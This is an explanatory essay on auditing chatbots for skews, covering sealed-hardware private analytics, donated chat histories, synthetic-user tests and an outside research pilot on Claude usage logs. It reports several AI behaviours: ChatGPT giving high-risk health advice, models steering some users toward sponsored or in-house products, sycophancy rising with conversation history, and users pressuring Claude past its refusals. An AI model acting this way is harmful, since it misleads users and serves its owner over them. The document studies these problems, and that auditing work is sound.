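In Urania and Signals, differential privacy limits what readers of the results can learn, but the provider still holds the raw text. Google has built a system that also closes off the provider's access to that text, at least for one app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, which transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones.

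The system depends on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that encrypt their memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. They can also produce a signed statement of which program they are running. If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. One of them runs Gemma, a language model whose weights Google has published, to answer a question such as "what topic is being discussed?" The program then counts the answers and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware.

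Outsiders can check much of this. Google has published the code, and before uploading anything, the phone confirms that the key service and the list of allowed programs appear in a public log. But Cheu and colleagues warn that the length of the encrypted data, the timing of the programs and their patterns of memory use might leak information. The design also assumes that the hardware's manufacturer isn't working with Google. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another layer of cryptography that reduces the need to trust any one party.

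This design could look for skews in how a chatbot behaves as well as in how people use it. Google says that a model inside the sealed hardware can rate the quality of Recorder's summaries, so in principle one could also ask it whether a chatbot's answer recommended its owner's product. But the proof covers only privacy. The list of allowed programs fixes the noise but not the question, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone asks the model. An outsider could therefore confirm that the noise was correct without knowing whether the question was fair or the model's answers were accurate. Accuracy may be a problem, as the model that Google used in Recorder had only 4 billion parameters, which is small for evaluating another model's answers. Google planned to add sealed graphics chips so that it could run larger models.

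For Google's Recorder results, Lagzdin and Ramage give a user-level budget of 1, but the technical paper by Cheu and colleagues treats each upload as a separate record. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once in the period the results cover. Cheu and colleagues propose to fix this by grouping each user's uploads inside the sealed hardware before adding noise. The system was still current in June 2026, when Tandon (2026) presented *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* at a conference of USENIX, a computing association. The slides published by USENIX again give a user-level budget of 1.

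Google's 2026 work on text clustering hasn't yet protected a person's whole history. Tucker-Ray and colleagues protected single conversations, and Cohen and colleagues tested Calliope only with protection for single documents. Calliope's noise can be adapted to provide the broader protection, but Cohen and colleagues left open how useful the results would then be.

Recorder's transcripts start on the user's phone, whereas a chatbot usually runs on the provider's servers. Keeping its conversations from the provider would mean running the chatbot in sealed hardware. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that Microsoft already offers such a service and that OpenAI and Anthropic are working in the same direction. Sealed hardware doesn't by itself stop the software inside from sending data out, so the team built a system that must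 record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can inspect before sending any data out. In a test with frequent calls to outside services, the system added about 0.5% to the time each task took.

The design doesn't cover combining data from several users, which any search for skews requires. A sealed chatbot would need a separate way to release noisy totals.

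## What can be learned from conversations that users donate?

An auditor who collects enough donated chat histories can study real use without the provider's permission. The donors have agreed to let researchers read the text, so people can check a model judge's verdicts against what the chatbot wrote.

### How researchers get the conversations

Most donors export their account data. Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to the personal data companies hold about them, and ChatGPT has an export feature that also works outside Europe. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 donors through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and paid each donor up to $12, including $5 for the conversations. Half of the donors lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain.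 For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected exports from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a similar site, Clickworker. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same approach for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with 613 donors across the four.

A browser extension can export the conversations instead. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built one for Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Researchers can also get conversations through a commercial panel, whose members sell access to their data. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from 2,626 Americans on such a panel, and received them with direct identifiers already removed.

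WildChat collected conversations through a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. Its users agreed beforehand to share what they wrote, and knowing that others might read it may have changed what they asked. People who donate exported chat histories, by contrast, wrote most of their messages before anyone invited them to a study.

Some projects remove personal details on the donor's own device, so those details never leave the donor's control. In the four-country panel, a script deleted names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. The Character.AI extension also worked locally, and let donors review their chats and black out passages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which uses the same four-country donations, describes automated removal of personal details after the data arrived. Both steps may have taken place, but donors can verify only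 what happens on their own device.

Other designs aim to keep people from reading donors' chats. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a privacy-preserving pipeline by Fang, Karny and colleagues, in the style of the "wrapped" summaries that music services send listeners each year. But if researchers receive summaries instead of text, they can't check the labels.

### Full histories and single sessions

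The main collections differ in both size and depth.

| Collection | People | Conversations | Recruitment | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2,641,054 | 4,743,336 | Users of a free chatbot | Mostly one short session per person |
| US and European export study | 300 | 138,231 | Paid, with at least 100 conversations over 90 days | Full ChatGPT histories |
| Four-country panel | 1,252 | 202,590 | Paid active users | Full ChatGPT histories, with age and gender |
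| Companion chats | 237 | 4,664 | Paid, from a survey of 1,131 people | Character.AI chats chosen by the donors, with survey answers |

About 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, and only 837 of its 2.6 million users would have met the export study's entry conditions. Karnam and colleagues compared 300 of these heavy users with their own donors. The donors averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation, against 2.6 for the WildChat users, and had been active for about twice as long (714 days against 333). This comparison covers only heavy users. The four-country panel did not require heavy use, and its members had an average of 162 conversations and a median of 60.

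Long chat histories help detect drift because they contain a chatbot's older answers as well as its recent ones. In the export study, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mostly after the release of GPT-4o. ChatGPT also began describing itself in human terms about twice as often. Such changes are hard to detect within the same people in WildChat, because so few of its users came back.

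### Judging ChatGPT's health advice

Most donation studies describe what people ask, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used the four-country panel to assess ChatGPT's answers. The study identified 15,555 health conversations from 754 people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview evaluated each reply in the context of the exchanges just before it. It rated how likely the reply was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be and how good the safeguards were, such as advice to see a doctor. It then gave the reply an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation received the score of its worst reply and counted as high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

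The median score was 6 in every country, but the share of conversations that were high-risk was 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. In another, it recommended diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia. Between 40 and 48% of questions about managing a condition were high-risk, compared with 8 to 12% of questions about general health information.

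In India, Brazil and Pakistan, the researchers found no significant difference between women and men. In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. This doesn't show that ChatGPT treated Nigerian women worse, because they may have asked riskier questions. For instance, 11% of their health conversations concerned a dependent, such as a child, versus 1% of men's. But this difference alone can't explain the gap. Even if all of those conversations were high-risk, about 19% of the women's other conversations would still have been high-risk, nearly twice the men's rate.

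Counterfactual replay would help separate the two explanations. The researchers could resend the women's opening messages with the user described as a man and have the judge score both sets of answers.

The high-risk rate also rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. In Brazil, for example, it rose from 6.2% to 34.6%. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, did better in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise may come from scoring each conversation by its worst reply. If every reply had a 4% chance of being high-risk, about 8% of conversations with two replies would be high-risk, and about 22% of those with six. Newer models could therefore look more dangerous just because people talk to them for longer. The researchers' adjustments for topic and country don't remove this effect, but measuring the rate per reply would.

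They then had the judge score 5,657 of the conversations again with a profile of the user drawn from their earlier chats. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting to someone who had mentioned surgery on their small intestine in an earlier chat, a danger that no single conversation would have revealed. The increase was larger for older users in three of the countries. The researchers attribute this to what older people had disclosed, such as chronic illnesses, rather than to different treatment by ChatGPT.

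The size of that increase is uncertain because the second set of instructions allowed the judge to take a point off for vulnerable users. The ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards also worsened under unchanged rules, which supports the finding. But the judge gave those ratings after reading about the user's illnesses, which could have made it more cautious about any advice. Giving the judge a different user's profile would test this. The study also doesn't establish that ChatGPT could see the earlier chats when it answered.

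To check the judge, one of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. This is a lenient test, because the reader knew the judge had flagged them. It also did not cover dangerous answers that the judge missed.

The choice of judge affects privacy as well as accuracy. Using Gemini avoided having OpenAI's models evaluate their own responses, but it sent the donors' health conversations to a second company. Karnam and colleagues labelled their donations with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, which already had the conversations. Zaman and Hoque ran Llama 3.3, an openly available model, on their university's computers, which could not handle a larger one.

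### Who donates and who doesn't

Donors may differ from other users in ways that affect the results. The companion study is a rare case where this can be measured, because 1,131 Character.AI users answered its survey and only 237 of them also donated chats, for an extra $20. Donors tended to be single, to have used the service for longer and to be more willing to tell a chatbot personal things. They also reported lower well-being. The paper's text says that donors used chatbots more intensely, but in its table, more intense users were less likely to donate when the other traits were held equal.

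About 80% of the donated sessions involved emotional or social support. The figure for all Character.AI users could be much lower, since people who confide in chatbots were more likely to donate. Donors also chose which conversations to share, and their choices can make a skew appear where none exists. Suppose a chatbot recommends its owner's product in 4% of relevant conversations with both group A and group B. People in group A are twice as likely to donate a conversation if it contains a recommendation, while a recommendation makes no difference to group B. The rate in the donated conversations will then be about 7.7% for group A and 4% for group B.

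Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model to correct for who donated. It first estimates each person's chance of donating from known traits, then adjusts the main result for hidden reasons that might affect both the donation and the outcome, which here was well-being. For donors, the model assumes that

$$\text{average outcome}=x\beta+\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}$$

The term $x\beta$ is the ordinary prediction from the person's traits and chatbot use. $\Phi(a)$ is the person's estimated chance of donating, and $\phi(a)$ is the height of the bell curve at $a$. $\sigma$ is the spread in the outcome that the prediction leaves unexplained, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the hidden reasons for donating correlate with that unexplained part. If $\rho$ is zero, no correction is needed.

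The fraction is about 1.37 for someone with a 21% chance of donating and 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance. The correction is larger for the first person because someone who was unlikely to donate, but did, probably had a strong hidden reason. Perhaps they were lonely and wanted someone to see their chats.

The model assumes that the hidden influences on donating and on the outcome follow a joint bell curve. It also works best with a factor that affects whether people donate but has no direct effect on the outcome. The companion study had no such factor, because everything it used to predict donation (length of use, gender, age and relationship status) also appears in its model of well-being. The correction therefore depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, which nobody can check for people who donated no chats. Offering a larger bonus to a randomly chosen half of the participants would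 have supplied the missing factor. Even then, the model would correct only for who donated, not for which conversations they picked or who joined Prolific.

### How many donors would it take to find 6% against 4%?

Suppose 300 people donate 162 conversations each, the average in the four-country panel, and 1% of the conversations are relevant to the owner's product. This gives

$$300\times162\times0.01\approx490$$

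relevant conversations, or about 245 per group instead of the 1,860 needed. A study of this size would find the gap between 6% and 4% only about one time in six. It would take about 2,300 donors to reach the usual 80% chance. The whole four-country panel would have slightly better than an even chance. Smaller studies, such as the one by Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, with 36 students and 10,536 messages, can describe how people use a chatbot but have no hope of finding a gap this small.

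Recruiting heavy users helps less than it seems to. The 300 donors in the export study averaged 461 conversations each, which would give about 1,380 relevant ones. But one person's conversations resemble each other, because the same person asks similar questions and the chatbot may remember earlier answers. If each person contributes $m$ relevant conversations, then $n$ of them are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

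independent ones, where $c$ runs from 0 (one person's conversations are no more alike than strangers') to 1 (they are all the same). With 4.6 relevant conversations per person and $c$ at 0.2, the 1,380 are worth about 800. New donors therefore add more information than longer histories do.

This matters for the gap in Nigeria too. The 2,976 health conversations there came from only 159 people, about 83 women and 76 men. If everyone had contributed equally, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap even if $c$ were 1. But the mean was 19 health conversations per person and the median was 6, so a few heavy users could account for much of the gap. For this reason, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their significance tests as only indicative. A better test would compare averages per person.

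### What scrubbed histories still reveal

A chat history can reveal demographic details about its writer even after messages stating such details are removed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took histories from 1,057 people in the four-country panel and removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3 to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1.

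| What the model inferred | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model correctly inferred a person's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. The result for country is less alarming than it looks, because anyone writing in Portuguese in this sample was almost certainly Brazilian and the filter didn't target place names. None of these three facts identifies anyone alone, although together they narrow the search.

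The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects. It placed about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It did not recognise any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old.

Such errors would also weaken a search for skews between inferred groups. The model was right about 76% of the people it labelled women and 79% of those it labelled men. If the true recommendation rates were 6% for women and 4% for men, the rates for the inferred groups would be about 5.5% and 4.4%. The gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.1, and the study would need more than three times as many conversations to detect it. Donors can report their own gender, which is an advantage over logs where a model has to guess it.

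Identifying a donor by name is harder, but it can happen. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of an AI interviewer asking 1,250 professionals about their work, with some details removed. Li linked six of the interviews to scientific works, and some of these were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt at a match took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

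Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also tested defences on synthetic interviews based on real people. When they masked the names in a sample of interviews that AI agents had identified, at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. These people had all discussed themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so they were easier to find than most. Even so, the result suggests that deleting names on a donor's device offers little protection to someone with a distinctive public career.

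A full chat history can expose far more than an interview about work. Zaman and Hoque's judge found personal health information in 21.3% of the panel's conversations and rated 3.6% as a high or extreme privacy risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted only 7.7% of the panel's conversations as being about health. The two studies used different definitions, but people also mention their health while asking about other things. Excluding conversations on medical topics therefore wouldn't remove all the medical facts.

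Donors can't always withdraw their conversations later. In the consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), Karnam and colleagues told donors that they couldn't delete a donated history on request. They kept no link between a history and its donor, which protects the donor's identity but also leaves no way to find the right file. They promised instead to delete the whole collection within three years of finishing the research.

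### People who never agreed

Donors can consent only for themselves, but their conversations often describe other people. The four-country donations include chats about children, former partners and a relative who had abused the user in childhood. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews implied criticism of their colleagues. Deleting names does little to protect these people if someone identifies the donor, because "my mother" or "my supervisor" may then refer to only one person. Unlike the donor, that person received no consent form or payment and may never learn that the conversation exists.

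Discarding every conversation about someone else would distort the comparisons researchers want to make. In Nigeria, leaving out those about dependents would remove 11% of the women's health conversations and 1% of the men's. The study would then lose many of the questions women ask as carers, such as the one about the baby exposed to tuberculosis, where a bad answer harms someone who never used the chatbot.

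## What can be learned from synthetic users?

An auditor who invents the users doesn't risk exposing donors or their relatives. The auditor also decides what each synthetic user asks and what the chatbot can find out about that user, so the test can separate causes that are mixed together in logs and donated conversations.

### How a matched test works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot recommends its owner's paid office software more often to men than to women. The auditor starts with personas, short descriptions of imaginary users. Survey data helps keep them realistic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) drew each persona's age, gender, race, location and education from US census figures. They then gave each persona one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, according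 to how common each type is among people of that age and gender.

One persona might be a 52-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio. The auditor makes two versions that differ in one fact visible to the chatbot, such as whether the account name is Karen or Kevin. Both send the same question about late invoices. The auditor repeats the test many times, because answers vary by chance, and resets the chatbot's memory between conversations. The auditor also alternates the two versions so that an update to the chatbot affects both. A person or model judge who can't see the name records whether each answer recommends the product.

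The last step is to subtract within each persona before averaging over all $P$ personas:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(r_{p,\text{Kevin}}-r_{p,\text{Karen}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommends the product to a persona under a given name. If the bookkeeper's rates are 10% as Kevin and 8% as Karen, and a student's are 5% and 3%, the average gap is 2 points. The bookkeeper gets more recommendations than the student, but this doesn't affect the average gap because each persona appears equally often under both names. In real logs, a gap between men and women could arise because more of the men are bookkeepers.

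A gap too large for chance must therefore come from the name. OpenAI's replay of real prompts supports the same kind of causal claim, but an outsider can run this test without logs. A name like "Karen" may suggest an age or a social class as well as a gender, so the auditor should use many names for each group.

### Fixed prompts, scripted accounts and model-played personas

The simplest synthetic user is a prompt that is the same every time. Wu and colleagues used such prompts in their flight-booking test, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't distort the result. The gap in sponsored recommendations between well-off and disadvantaged users averaged 15 points, but was 62 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Having models reason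 before answering raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 17.5 points for well-off users, but didn't raise it for disadvantaged ones.

Fixed prompts give the auditor complete control, but the results may depend on how they are worded. Wu and colleagues reworded the instruction about sponsors twice and found no significant change. But *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a short addition to the user's request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. An auditor whose prompts happened to ask for a table could have concluded that there was almost no problem.

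Auditors can reduce this risk by using questions from real users. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their 117 shopping questions from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept the original spelling. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The researchers also sent each question to ChatGPT's website and its programming interface less than a third of a second apart. On average, only 12% of the websites cited in either answer appeared in both. A test of commercial advice should therefore use the product that shoppers use.

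Scripted accounts give synthetic users a stored identity. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a political audit with three new ChatGPT accounts. Two had memory on, one storing statements typical of a Republican voter and the other storing statements typical of a Democratic voter. The third had memory off, and the researchers used it to ask questions with no persona or with a persona in ChatGPT's custom instructions. This design tests memory and custom instructions, which a bare prompt leaves out. But because each party had only one memory account, a quirk of a single account could look like a political skew.

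Unlike a fixed prompt or a script, a persona played by a language model can react to an unexpected answer. It can object, ask for something cheaper or change the subject, so it can explore the longer conversations in which some skews develop. As in replays with a simulated user, the model may write to a stereotype. Morosini and colleagues avoided this by giving every copy of a persona the same instructions and changing only what the platform could see. In a chatbot audit, the name would appear in the account's profile but not in the simulator's instructions. Kevin's second message could still differ from Karen's, but only by chance or because the chatbot had answered them differently.

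### A shopping assistant, a social feed and a companion

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) varied the user's dialect, which stays the same when only a name is changed. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* describes their audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used a rule-based program to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typos. They entered the resulting 720 prompts in Amazon's app by hand.

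Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in those three varieties than in standard American English. Many of the errors were caused by a missing "is". When a question about a product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When the same kind of question left it out, as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69%) and searched for other products instead. The 36 prompts include several versions of the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than 36 unrelated ones, but chance is unlikely to explain a 63-point gap. Amazon could also act on the finding, because it identifies the wording that causes the failure. Harvey and colleagues warn that prompts rewritten by a program show bias against text in a dialect. How Rufus treats Black Americans also depends on how they write to it.

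The largest audit using personas played by a language model examined the social network X, whose feed is easier to log than a chatbot's conversations. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. Each of 14 personas had 80 accounts, divided equally between a baseline and versions with a different age, gender or location. GPT-4o read every post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. X's algorithmic feed contained 39% more toxic posts than its chronological one. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, and there was no clear change for right-leaning ones.

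Averaged over all personas, changing the age, gender or location had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 comparisons passed the usual 5% test, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and broader statistical tests also found that the effects differed between personas. The same change seems to have pushed the feed in opposite directions for different personas, though the researchers call this part exploratory because each version had only 20 accounts. Chatbot audits that compare only averages could miss such effects. For example, a chatbot could push a product on retired men and on young women, and the average gap between men and women would be zero.

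Synthetic users have taught us less about vulnerable people, and the best recent audit used real users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined 145 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI with 386 from a controlled study, in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a version of GPT-4.1 that could recall earlier sessions. A model labelled each user message with one of five states, such as inner distress, and each reply with one of seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was in each state.

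GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went on. When users expressed inner distress, the chance that it asked one fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. It also set limits and referred users elsewhere more often. The mix of user states stayed about the same, so a change in the users is a less likely explanation for the drift. A single-session test would not have detected it.

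The study's donated data are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 answered inner distress with practical advice 30 points more often than Replika did, but different people had talked to each chatbot, under different conditions. Synthetic users could resolve some of this uncertainty. For example, an auditor could give one account four weeks of history and another none, then send both the same distressed message to test whether the remembered history causes the drift.

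### Why the results don't give a rate for real users

None of these synthetic tests requires access to strangers' private conversations, but without that access the auditor doesn't know what real users ask, or how often.

Suppose a chatbot recommends its owner's product to men 10 percentage points more often than to women in answers about invoices, and equally often in answers about spreadsheets. An auditor who asks about each topic half the time will report a gap of 5 points. If only 4% of real questions on the two topics concern invoices, the gap in real use is 0.4 points. The auditor's figure is correct for the test prompts, but estimating the gap for users requires weighting each topic by its share of real questions, which only logs or donated histories can supply. Using realistic personas based on census data doesn't solve this, because a census records how many bookkeepers there are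 but not how many of them ask a chatbot about invoices.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Model-played personas also don't write or behave much like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulators played the same airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, with the same AI agent serving them all. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to human users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which volunteered more information and complained less.

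Other comparisons support this. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations that people and simulated users had with the same models, and rated how much each user flattered or merely agreed with the assistant. On a ten-point scale, people averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat conversations averaged 4.3 turns, while those with simulators given a persona and a goal averaged 7.9. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a standard test of AI agents gives simulated customers their goal in advance, so they can't decide against it. This is a serious defect for studying sales pressure, because a real customer's main defence is to leave.

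The errors are also uneven across groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American and Indian English, and switching the model that simulated them changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) cites evidence that models portray groups, particularly marginalised ones, as less varied than they are. According to research discussed in *The Personality Trap* (2026), small changes in how a prompt introduces a persona can make the portrayal much more stereotyped.

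Synthetic users also typically start with no conversation history, while the ChatGPT users who donated their histories in the US and European export study had 461 conversations each on average. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they have more of the user's earlier conversation to draw on, so tests with synthetic users probably miss some sycophancy.

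Better simulators may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, behaved more like real users than ordinary models did. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a version of UserLM scored only 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models. The first result may overstate UserLM's realism, because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which the researchers expected to favour UserLM. The second may understate it, because Zhou and colleagues suspect that UserLM struggled to follow their detailed role-playing instructions. When they told another simulator to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

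### When a simulator's errors cancel

Morosini and colleagues have a reply to these criticisms. They don't need a simulator that behaves exactly like a person, only one that behaves the same way in both versions of a persona. If its politeness adds $b$ to the recommendation rate under either name, then

$$(r_{\text{Kevin}}+b)-(r_{\text{Karen}}+b)=r_{\text{Kevin}}-r_{\text{Karen}}$$

and the error disappears. This is a good answer to the complaint that simulated users are too polite or too wordy, but it works only when the error adds the same amount to both sides.

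An audit with synthetic users fails when the simulator distorts one group more than the other. Suppose a chatbot misunderstands 10% of real messages in both American and Indian English. If the simulator exaggerates Indian English so much that the chatbot misunderstands 20% of the simulated messages, the audit will show a 10-point skew that no real user experiences. For this reason, Harvey and colleagues advise against having language models write dialect. Leaving the group out of the simulator's instructions prevents the problem when the auditor varies a name, but not when the audit tests how the chatbot responds to different ways of writing.

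Errors also fail to cancel when the skew appears only after behaviour that the simulator seldom produces. Suppose a chatbot treats men and women alike until they disagree with it, and then gives way to men 20 percentage points more often. If real users disagree in 15% of conversations, the overall gap is 3 points. If simulated users disagree in only 2%, the audit will measure a gap of 0.4 points and probably miss it, even though the simulator behaves identically under both names. Similarly, typos worsened the disadvantage that some dialects faced with Rufus, so a simulator that never mistyped would have understated it.

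Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the main conclusion also holds for these people, the auditor has some reason to extend it to real users. The smaller set still has to be large enough to show a difference. In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, which teaches researchers to check simulators, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat a single match between a person and a simulator as a way to find faults, not as statistical proof.

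### Finding 6% against 4%, and what it costs

With synthetic users, the auditor needs only 3,720 conversations in total, 1,860 per group, because every conversation is relevant. The auditor could create two versions of each of 62 personas and run 30 conversations per version. Thirty conversations per version are far too few to judge any one persona, because the expected counts are only 1.8 recommendations for one version and 1.2 for the other.

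Adding personas is usually better than adding repetitions. Suppose the name adds 2 points on average, but the effect varies between personas with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows the chance of finding the average gap if the auditor wants a conclusion about users in general, not just the personas tested.

| Personas | Conversations per version of each | Chance of finding the gap |
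|---|---|---|
| 14 | 133 | about 34% |
| 62 | 30 | about 63% |
| 620 | 3 | about 78% |

All three designs use about 3,720 conversations. The first has as many personas as the audit of X and would miss the gap about two-thirds of the time.

Generating 3,720 conversations would cost only about $210 in computing. This estimate assumes four exchanges per conversation, with 100 words from the user and 300 from the chatbot each time, and a 300-word persona. Because both models reread the conversation at every step, each conversation involves about 6,400 words of reading and 1,600 of writing. The estimate uses illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, with four tokens to every three words. At one minute per conversation, people could check all of them in 62 hours, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on a model judge. Because the users are synthetic, the auditor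 wouldn't have to worry about anybody's privacy either.

That price covers testing through the programming interface, which may not show a skew that exists in the consumer app. Testing the app by hand, at two minutes per exchange, would take about 500 hours, or $10,000 at $20 an hour. Software can run the tests in the app instead, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues showed for visitors who hadn't logged in. But an audit that relies on stored names or memories needs accounts, which the provider may block or recognise as test accounts.

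A cheaper alternative is to build a copy of the chatbot from a similar model and the provider's instructions, if someone has extracted them. Harvey and colleagues tried this with Rufus, and their copy matched the original on when to sound unsure in over 90% of cases. That may be close enough to detect a dialect that causes failures in most answers, but not to detect a gap of 2 points, because a copy that disagrees with the original even 5% of the time could easily create or hide a gap that small.

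## Can outside auditors question a company's private logs?

The provider's own logs contain more conversations than donated histories usually do, and they include the real mix of questions, which synthetic users can't supply. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups investigate their own questions using Claude conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data (Anthropic, 2026).

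### How the pilot worked

The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and it already knew them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot.

Under the agreements, each group decided what to study and how. Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups are free to publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic.

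Work began in February. Each group drafted its facets, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put them into a form the system could run. After a trial on WildChat, the researchers could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them. Anthropic then ran the questions on a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, while METR studied Claude Code, the company's programming tool, over a period that included the release of a new model.

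The researchers received cluster descriptions, tallies and tables relating pairs of facets, but never saw the conversations themselves. Stanford's results covered 891 clusters across 17 facets. Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before handing over the results, and redacted or removed some.

| Group | Share of clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
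| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic removed completely. The company says it shared most descriptions of misuse, withheld only those showing how people got around Claude's safeguards, and gave the researchers a reason each time.

Shao and colleagues, the Stanford team, instead say that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, and that every statistic in the paper describes the rest. This matters because deleting conversations, unlike redacting descriptions, changes every percentage. The Stanford results fit Anthropic's account of redaction better. They still include a cluster of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals, and the team attributes 0.6% of difficult conversations to users with adversarial intentions. But readers shouldn't have to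 infer from the results what the company removed.

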